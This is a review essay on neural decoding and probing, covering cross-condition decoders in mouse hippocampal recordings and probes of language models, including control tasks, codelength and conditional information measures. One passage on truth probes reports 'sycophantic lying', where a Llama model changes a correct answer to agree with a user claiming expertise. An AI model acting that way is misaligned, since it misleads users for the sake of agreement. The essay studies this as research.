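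The decoders predicted which of three zones the mouse was in, treating the left and right arms as equivalent. All were linear and used spike counts from about the last 0.4 seconds. The main one, a Poisson decoder, estimates each neuron's average firing rate in each zone and picks the zone that makes the observed counts most probable.

Chen and colleagues train one decoder in each condition and test each decoder in both conditions. If the encoding is the same in both, a decoder's expected accuracy is also the same, however its training turned out. They reject the simpler test of comparing the two decoders on the same test data because two training samples rarely produce identical decoders. With enough test data, the difference between the decoders would be significant even if the encoding had not changed.

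They made three corrections because the mice moved freely. First, they randomly discarded samples until every test set had the same number from each zone, and they balanced the training sets too.

Second, they trained separate decoders for movement towards the arms and movement back to the base, then averaged the results. Neurons may encode location differently in the two directions, so a difference in how much the mice moved each way could look like an effect of the task. Without this separation, the p-value was lower in all 12 sessions, and in one session it fell from 0.036 to about one in a billion.

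The third correction was for correlated samples. The recordings have 25 samples a second, and a decoder that is wrong at one moment is likely to be wrong at the next. If errors more than k samples apart are independent, the variance of the measured accuracy is at most about k times what the usual formula gives. Chen and colleagues set k to 12 samples, or about half a second, mainly because successive decoding windows overlap. They also estimated k from the data as the first lag at which the correlation between a decoder's errors fell to zero, which gave values from 39 to 58.

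The table gives results for five of the sessions. The accuracies are averages over both conditions and both directions of movement.

| Session | Accuracy within a condition | Accuracy across conditions | p-value, factor of 12 | p-value, estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse 38, first | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.00005 | 0.042 |
| Mouse 36, second | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.0014 | 0.126 |
| Mouse 37, first | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.0017 | 0.081 |
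| Mouse 44 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.048 | 0.213 |
| Mouse 43 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.113 | 0.269 |

In the first session with mouse 38, accuracy across conditions was barely above the base rate of 1/3. In most other sessions it was well above the base rate, so much of the encoding carried over from one condition to another.

With a factor of 12, the difference was significant at the 5 percent level in 11 of the 12 sessions, but it was significant in only one with the estimated factors. If there were no real differences, 12 independent tests at this level could produce at least one significant result up to 46 percent of the time.

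Chen and colleagues think the estimated factors are too high, which is plausible. For a long recording, the true factor is 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at all lags. This equals the lag at which the correlation reaches zero if the correlation falls linearly, and is smaller if most of the fall comes early. However, they do not show that 12 is high enough. The p-values can be recalculated for other factors because the test statistic is inversely proportional to the square root of the factor. Doubling the factor to 24 would leave 8 of the 12 sessions significant.

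The consistency of the results is stronger evidence than any single session's p-value. Accuracy was lower across conditions than within them in every session, by 0.06 to 0.26. If the encoding were the same in both conditions, the seven mice other than the one used to develop the method would all show a positive average divergence only about once in 128 times. This argument does not depend on the factor, but it can't rule out other systematic differences. For example, the task always came before the free exploration, so a gradual drift in the recordings would also lower the accuracy across conditions.

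Chen and colleagues also simulated mice whose neurons encoded location identically in both conditions. Their test gave no false positives, while the six standard tests they tried gave too many, partly because those tests treat successive samples as independent. On the real data, the standard tests gave p-values below 10⁻⁵¹ in every session, which greatly overstate the evidence.

### Probes tested on other datasets

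Language model researchers run similar experiments when they train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish truth from falsehood. Five of their datasets covered different types of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. In another, the model either kept its original answer or changed it to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They call changing the answer in this way sycophantic lying.

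Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out data from its own dataset. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world, but a probe trained on sycophantic lying had only 0.60 on definitions, where 0.5 is chance. Nearly all of the drop to 0.60 is divergence, in the terms used above, and not a sign that definitions are harder to decode, since probes trained on definitions decoded them almost perfectly.

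In other cases, such as Garg's probes of small transformers, much of the drop in accuracy comes from the new data. Training a second probe on the new dataset is the simplest way to distinguish the two causes.

A low score can also mean that the probe ranks cases in reverse. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so reversing the probe's ranking would make it almost perfect. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belonged together would give this result. In the middle layers, such probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

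Ying and colleagues found a milder reversal. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they labeled true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. Probes trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. The reversed labels are the obvious explanation for a score this far below the chance level of 0.5.

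Some probes depend on cues that happen to correlate with the target in the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to rate the proficiency of language learners from their writing. The probes' agreement with the true ratings fell by 37.9 percent on other collections of texts. The paper argues that the probes had relied partly on the text's topic and language.

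A probe's accuracy can drop on a new dataset even when its AUROC does not. If every activation the probe uses shifts by a constant, the order of the scores stays the same but the cutoff is in the wrong place. A few labelled cases from the new dataset are enough to correct it.

### When transfer succeeds

Some probes lose little accuracy when tested on a new kind of data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on grammatical phenomena other than the one they were trained on. When the probes used activations from the final part of the sentence, those trained and tested on the same phenomenon were on average only 6.64 percent more accurate than those tested on a different one.

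The result can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and tested them on three sets of questions. Because the sets had different base rates, the paper compared accuracy gains. Probes of Llama 3.2 3B kept 81 percent of their gain on new sets, but probes of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost theirs.

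In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) moved probes between models instead of datasets. They trained truth probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the instruction-following version. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.91 percent accurate, while a probe trained on the instruction-following model itself was 94.65 percent accurate. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives an estimated divergence of −0.013. The true divergence cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because the second probe was not the best available. Du and colleagues trained both probes on five other datasets and set the weights to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, which need not minimise errors.

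The estimated divergence ranged from −0.038 to 0.023 across six datasets. Du and colleagues conclude that the further training preserved the model's representation of truth. Their results show that the same boundary works well in both models, but the encodings could still differ in other ways, as with the fair bit. Ying and colleagues did find a change for sycophantic lying. Probes trained on other types of truth detected it with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

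### Whether failed transfer rules out a shared decoder

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Probes transferred well among three sets of general factual questions but poorly to biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes also had nearly perpendicular weights. Azizian and colleagues conclude that how models represent correctness depends on the task.

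Ying and colleagues argue that a single probe can work for two datasets even if a probe trained on one does poorly on the other. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Each of their activation vectors has 8,192 numbers, and most of their datasets have only about 1,200 statements, so many probes can fit one dataset almost equally well. As with exact ties, the probe that training produces may not be one that works on other datasets.

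The angle between two probes is weak evidence too. Activations barely vary along most directions, so two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues use a similarity measure that takes this into account and equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine of the angle explained 56 percent. The high figure is expected, since a probe whose scores closely track those of a near-perfect probe must also do well.

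However, a jointly trained probe's success does not show that the model has one general representation of truth. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. But adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well, so the joint probe may combine seven separate signals. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own general probes.

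A stricter test is to train a decoder on every dataset except one and evaluate it on the one left out. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance fell substantially on all seven datasets. This result is more relevant to someone who wants to use a probe on a new kind of question, because a shared decoder is of little use if finding it requires labelled examples of that kind.

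## Accuracy and cross-entropy in probes of language models

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends partly on what the representation contains and partly on what the probe learned from the labels. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studying how language models represent grammar argued about whether and how to separate the two. Much of the disagreement arose because they used accuracy, log loss and mutual information to answer different questions.

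### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes could learn labels that had nothing to do with grammar. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word three representations, one from each of layers 0, 1 and 2. Only those from layers 1 and 2 depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

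For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. If "run" drew "adjective", every "run" counted as an adjective. A probe can learn this only by memorising the tag of each word, so apart from lucky guesses it can be right only about words that were in its training data. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's *selectivity*. These are their results for layer 1, in percent:

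| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is the most accurate on real tags, but it could have got much of that accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

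On a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each vocabulary word always attached to the same one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control.

Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers in opposite orders. Linear probes of parts of speech were slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2 percent) than on layer 2 (96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1, which would help it with both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

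The representation still carries information about random tags, however. Once the experimenter fixes the random dictionary, each word determines its control tag, and the activations almost certainly determine the word. The mutual information between the activations and the control tag therefore equals the tag's full entropy. Barez and colleagues describe random labels as a way to break any genuine relationship between the activations and the target property. Hewitt and Liang's labels break the link with grammar but keep the link with the word, and control accuracy measures how easily a probe can use that remaining link.

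*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe's accuracy was 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that accuracy on random tags may not be due to the probe alone.

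### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the random tags but replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, the number of bits would be the probe's total log loss. Since they don't, the message needs extra bits to make up for Bob's lack of a probe.

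In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. They also divide the data into eleven blocks. The first contains 0.1 percent of the cases, and each later block roughly doubles the total.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block with a uniform code, at a cost of log k bits each for k possible labels.
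3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same data and seed, so they get the same probe.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. Each label y costs −log q(y) bits, where q is the probe's forecast.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the codelength. It is short when a probe forecasts well after seeing little data. For example, take 800 fair binary labels, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first 100 labels always cost 100 bits. The table gives the average log loss on each later block for two representations:

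| | Labels 101–200 | Labels 201–400 | Labels 401–800 | Codelength (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to learn | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 250 |
| Slow to learn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 390 |

Both probes end with a loss of 0.2 bits and might have the same accuracy, but the second representation needs 140 more bits because its probe learned more slowly.

Voita and Titov found that probes of ELMo's layer 0 had similar accuracy on real and random tags, but the codelength was much shorter for the real tags. A probe with two hidden layers of 50 units predicted 93.7 percent of real tags and 93.1 percent of random tags correctly, with codelengths of 166 kilobits for the real tags and 416 for the random ones. A uniform code for all 950,000 labels would take more than 5,000 kilobits. With 1,000 units per layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 percent against 93.7), but the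 codelength was still longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that have to be precise. Training removes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. Starting with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags on layer 0, but 214 and 137 for the random tags. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes earlier evidence that variational codes are often much longer than online ones. But Voita and Titov found that the two agreed closely, and the online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

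Codelength was more stable than accuracy in these experiments. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 versus 97.31 percent) and less accurate with another (97.38 versus 97.48 percent), while the codelengths of the two layers remained clearly different. Across ten probe designs, the online codelength for layer 0 ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits for real tags. The range for random tags was wider, from 275 to 438 kilobits, but real tags had the shorter code with every design.

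Codelength also distinguishes trained models from random ones. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and probed a larger set of part-of-speech labels. Accuracy on layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, while codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The codelength for layer 0 was much longer, at 462 kilobits, because even a random layer 1 mixes in information about neighbouring words.

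Voita and Titov are too harsh in calling accuracy "wrong" when it is higher for random tags than for real ones. On layer 0, the word determines its random tag but not always its real one, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible accuracy is therefore higher for the random tags, and the representation removes a larger share of their entropy. The codelength is shorter for the real tags because the random dictionary takes a lot of data to learn. With enough text, and a probe large enough to memorise the vocabulary, nearly all of the random tags would take almost no bits to encode, while ambiguous words in the real task would still take some. The real tags would then have the longer codelength, so a codelength describes a representation together with a particular amount of data.

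### The dispute over complex probes

Hewitt and Liang's results seemed to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the question is how much information a representation X has about a property Y, the natural answer is the mutual information I(X;Y). Any probe's cross-entropy is at least H(Y|X), so

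I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

A better probe makes the right side larger and so tightens the bound. Researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference, in terms of information, between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict that property from the representation.

They also object to penalising memorisation. Learning a language involves memorising many words, so a probe that is bad at memorising may miss real linguistic knowledge. A control task in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb also lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, so a simple lookup table would be the best possible probe for it.

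They proposed a *control function* in place of random labels. It removes information from the representation, in their case by replacing the representation of a word in context with a fixed embedding of the word alone. The drop in mutual information measures how much information the context contributes. They tested this on multilingual BERT, a language model, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

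In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText embeddings, which ignore context, and 0.23 bits with BERT, so context appeared to add 0.16 bits of information. But in Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.36 bits with BERT. BERT had the lower cross-entropy in only five of the eleven languages. For labels of grammatical relations between words, BERT's cross-entropy was lower in all eleven, by at most 12 percent of the labels' entropy.

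A negative gain like the one in Turkish is impossible for true mutual information, because BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText embedding. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gain to the difficulty of learning that relationship from limited data. They are surely right, but this means that even their powerful probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

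They accept a more damaging consequence of their argument. A language model's activations for a whole sentence determine the sentence, so by the data processing inequality the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts only about the language, not the model. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but they don't offer one.

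*Conditional probing* instead concludes from the same inequality that the purpose of probing was never to estimate mutual information. It uses V-information, where the family of probes is a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. On this view, a researcher should choose the family for reasons unrelated to its score, and then find the best probe within it.

This is the more useful position for studying models, since the quantity Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate is known in advance for whole sentences. Their advice still applies within a family of probes, where a badly trained probe is never preferable to a well-trained one. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which looks for the neurons that encode a property, ranks probes by held-out cross-entropy but acknowledges a mismatch between this criterion and its aim of studying how the information is arranged.

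### What the cross-entropy of a probe contains

An identity set out by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, makes it easier to see what each side was measuring. Write KL for the average divergence between the true probabilities p(y|x) and the probe's forecasts. Then

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(X;Y) + KL.

A probe's expected cross-entropy is H(Y) − I(X;Y) + KL, where X is the representation and Y is the property being predicted. The first two terms equal H(Y|X), the lowest possible loss, and the KL term is the probe's excess loss. H(Y) does not depend on the probe or the representation, so a low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that makes good use of a less informative one.

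The two reports of a coin toss used earlier show that probes can have the same cross-entropy even when one report has much more information, because a difference in KL can offset the difference in information. The noisy report, which is right 80 percent of the time, has 0.278 bits of information. A probe that gives the reported result its correct probability of 80 percent has a KL of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.722 bits. The intermittent report, which reveals the result half the time and is otherwise blank, has 0.5 bits of information. If its probe gives a probability of only 73.5 percent to a result that the report has revealed, the KL is 0.222 bits and the cross-entropy is also 0.722 bits.

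Each of the rival measures treats the KL term differently:

| Measure | How it treats KL |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Excludes it, so researchers try to make it as small as possible |
| V-information | Subtracts the smallest KL that any probe in the family can reach |
| Estimate from a fitted probe | Subtracts the KL of that probe, including any faults in its training |
| Online codelength | Adds up the KL of every probe used along the way |

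The last row holds because encoding each label takes H(Y|X) bits on average, plus the KL divergence of the probe that encodes it, so the expected codelength for n labels is n × H(Y|X) plus the sum of the KL terms. With the random tags on layer 0, H(Y|X) is zero, so all 416 kilobits of the codelength come from probes that had not yet learned the dictionary.

The identity also explains the argument about memorisation. Suppose we measure selectivity by log loss, as the control task's cross-entropy minus the real task's. Apart from constants, it equals

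I(X;Y) + KL on the control task − KL on the real task.

Zhu and Rudzicz point out that this tracks mutual information if the probe fits both tasks about equally well, and that the control function of Pimentel and colleagues has an error of the same form. But selectivity was meant to favour probes that fit the control task badly. A probe can become more selective just by getting worse at memorising, even if it extracts the same information about grammar.

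Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These values are too low to support their claim that the criteria "highly agree". They consider the values high because they are similar to the correlations between accuracy and log loss for a single criterion, but those were also low, from 0.06 to 0.18. A better reading is that accuracy and log loss selected quite different probes even with the task and the control held fixed.

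### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as a context-free word embedding, from the score of the representation. The difference can be misleading when the two contain different information. Suppose the target consists of two independent fair bits. The baseline reveals the first bit, and the representation reveals the second bit half the time. The representation has 0.5 bits of information about the target and the baseline has 1, so the difference is −0.5. Yet the representation adds 0.5 bits to what the baseline provides.

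*Conditional probing* measures this second quantity. It trains one probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the representation, and another on the baseline and the representation together. The drop in log loss from the first probe to the second estimates the conditional V-information. Because the second probe also receives the baseline, the representation isn't penalized for omitting information that the baseline already supplies.

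The paper used linear probes to reconsider Hewitt and Liang's question about the layers of ELMo, with layer 0 as the baseline. The table gives some of the results in bits:

| Target | Simple difference, layer 1 | Simple difference, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
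| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halves the gap between the layers. Much of the information that layer 2 seemed to have lost was about the word itself, which layer 0 already supplies. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings, part-of-speech information also appeared to fade in the later layers, but the information that was not already in the embeddings lasted much longer. Conditioning did not change the trend for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

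The true conditional value can't be lower than the simple difference, since a probe given both the baseline and the representation can do at least as well as one given the representation alone. For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional value is 0.17 and the simple difference is 0.18, so these figures must include a small error from fitting or rounding.

### When a probe improves without new information

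A positive conditional V-information shows that the representation helps a probe of the chosen kind. The representation may still contain no information that the baseline lacks, as Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, a study of image classifiers called vision transformers. Some of these models make internal *routing* decisions, such as which component will process an input. Other researchers had found that probes predict a model's mistakes better from its confidence and routing together than from its confidence alone.

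In their counterexample, the model's output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the routing signal is R = O². The model is correct with probability 0.731 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 when O is 0. O determines R, so R adds no information beyond O.

A logistic probe on O alone can only make its forecast rise or fall steadily with O. The true probabilities are the same at −1 and 1, so neither a rising nor a falling forecast helps, and the best forecast is a constant 65.4 percent, with a log loss of 0.645 nats. With R as a second input, the probe can give the right probability at each value of O, and its loss falls to 0.619 nats. The gain of 0.0257 nats would remain with unlimited data, or if the first probe had an extra input of zeros to give both probes the same number of weights.

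Adding the product AB to two bits has the same effect in the exclusive-or example. In both cases, the new feature supplies the result of a computation that the probe can't perform. Accuracy would not have given a false positive here, but only because it is less sensitive. "Correct" is always a best guess, so the best accuracy is 0.654 with or without R.

Liang and colleagues then checked how often false gains occur. They kept the real outputs and routing signals of six trained models, but drew new "correct" and "incorrect" labels at random, with probabilities that depended only on the model's confidence, so routing could not contain any further information about the labels. They counted a gain when the 95 percent intervals for the improvement in log loss and in Brier score were both above zero. A linear probe never showed a gain, but a small neural network did in 308 of 600 evaluations.

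These gains came from the choice of when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss and Brier score. Many versions of a probe give the same top answers, so accuracy barely distinguishes them, even if their probabilities differ greatly. The limits of the probe's family can't explain the gains, because a simple logistic function of confidence had generated the labels.

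To confirm this, Liang and colleagues took two versions of each probe from the same training runs, one selected by accuracy and the other by log loss. Selecting by accuracy produced 50 false gains in 120 evaluations, and selecting by log loss produced none. The baseline probe, which had no routing, was taken on average from the 18th pass through the data when selected by accuracy and from the 56th when selected by log loss. The earlier version's loss was 0.0264 nats above that of the true probabilities, compared with 0.0007 for the later one. Most of the apparent benefit of routing came from using a baseline from too early in training. In a separate implementation, replacing the routing signal with random noise gave 80 false gains in 120 evaluations with selection by accuracy and none with selection by log loss.

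The corrected comparison has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss a real signal. When Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.005 nats, the comparison detected it in none of 20 attempts in either of two settings. A conditional permutation test detected it in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. This test repeatedly reassigns routing signals among cases with similar outputs, retrains the probe each time, and checks whether the probe does unusually well with the real assignment. It relies on an estimate of how routing varies with the outputs, so a poor estimate can make its results misleading.

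On the models' real mistakes, the test gave repeated evidence of extra information in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output. None of the 12 met the stricter requirement that real routing also beat random noise. There is therefore only weak evidence that routing contains information about mistakes that the outputs lack, despite apparent gains of up to 0.069 nats with the original method.

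### How much a small probe could learn unaided

Other work tries to show that a probe is too small to have reached its accuracy without information from the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, trained probes to read the answers to reasoning problems from language models before the models had written anything. They prove a limit on how well such a probe could do if the model contained no information about the answers.

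Suppose there are N training cases with random, balanced binary labels, and the probe's weights can store at most P bits. Its guesses then have at most P bits of information about the N labels, so at least N − P bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate, and a standard inequality simplifies the result to

expected accuracy ≤ ½ + √[(ln 2 / 2) × P/N].

If the probe can store 200 bits and there are 10,000 cases, its expected training accuracy is at most 0.583. But the limit reaches 1, and so no longer constrains accuracy, when the probe can store about 0.72 bits per case. For the largest training sets in the study, which had 20,000 cases, that is about 14,400 bits, or 900 weights stored at 16 bits each. Even a linear classifier on one layer of these models has thousands of weights, so the theorem hardly limits the accuracy of the actual probes unless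 they could use only a small part of their capacity.

It also concerns accuracy on the training cases, whereas the study reports accuracy on new ones. Memorising random labels doesn't help with new cases, so a good score on them rules out pure memorisation. But the probe could still have learned part of the real task from features that any network would provide.

Probing a model with random weights tests for this directly. In one set of problems, the probe had to identify how two categories are related from a chain of statements such as "All S are Q", and the four possible answers were equally common.

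| Version of the problem | Base rate | Random model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements in order | 25% | 57% | 100% |
| Statements shuffled | 25% | 55% | 100% |
| Shuffled, with irrelevant statements | 25% | 35% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the random model does about as well as guessing the most common answer. That is roughly true of their other problems but not of these, where the probe on the random model had more than twice the base rate's accuracy on two versions. The trained model still does much better, so most of their conclusion holds. However, the accuracy gain from training is 43 points in the first row, not 75.

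*Formalizing the Binding Problem* shows how much an estimate in bits can depend on the probe. Each image contained 18 of 64 possible objects, such as a red square, and the entropy of the combination was 39.9 bits. The probes read a single vector that a vision transformer produces to summarize the whole image.

| Probe | Share of errors eliminated | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37.4% | 5.7 |
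| Quadratic | 63.0% | 17.9 |
| Deep neural network | 64.4% | 19.4 |

The share of errors eliminated is Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, averaged over the objects. By that measure the linear probe achieves more than half of what the deep network does, but by estimated information it achieves less than a third. This difference is partly due to the starting point of 39.9 bits, which reflects rules about which objects can appear together. A linear probe may be unable to express those rules even when it has the earlier answers. Its estimated information would probably be higher if it were measured against the best linear forecast without the image.

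The paper infers that the summary vector has less than half of the information about which objects are present. The figure of 19.4 bits is a lower bound, but the much larger network improved only slightly on the quadratic probe, which makes it less likely that the vector has much more. A probe given the vectors for all parts of the image recovered 36.8 bits, so the model as a whole had most of the information.

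### Decodable and used information

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information. For example, a system might have two internal units and a binary target whose two values are equally likely. The first unit matches the target 80 percent of the time, and the system copies it as its answer. The second always matches the target, but no later step uses it. A probe's accuracy is 0.8 on the first unit and 1 on the second.

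Fixing only the second unit at zero leaves the system's accuracy at 0.8. Fixing only the first at zero lowers it to 0.5, although a probe of the second unit is always right. The second unit has the higher decoding accuracy, log-loss score and mutual information, but removing it makes no difference to the system's behaviour. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* accordingly warns that its probes may find information that the model can't use to produce its output.

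Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a gap in language models. On the hardest true-or-false version of the category problems, a probe of the base model was 92 percent accurate before the model wrote anything. But at that stage a probe's probabilities, which reflect how clearly it could read the answer, barely predicted which problems a model would go on to answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.57 for an instruction-following model and 0.53 for one trained to reason at length, where 0.5 is chance. After the models had written out their reasoning, it was 0.85 and 0.88. These correlations don't prove that the models ignored the early information.

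Interventions provide more direct evidence. *Patching* means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and observing the effect on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched states from a model's written reasoning, and some patches led to a correct answer while others failed. The paper also trained probes to predict from a state whether its patch would succeed. The target is the result of an intervention, so the probe is trained to detect whatever distinguishes states that can lead the model to a correct answer.

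Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to test for this. One control gives all states from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position the same but means the labels no longer correspond to individual states.

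All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with an AUROC that was higher by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe can therefore use differences between states from the same position to predict whether they help the model. The patches show that some of these states can affect the answer, but showing that the feature found by the probe is responsible would require changing that feature alone.

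The same questions apply to recordings of neurons. In the marmoset experiment, the activity of hippocampal neurons could be used to identify which zone of the maze the animal was in. But the activity may not be specific to location, because each zone also looks different to the animal. Separating the effects of location and view requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Even neurons that respond only to location might not affect where the animal goes next. Testing this would require altering their activity and seeing whether the animal's choices change.
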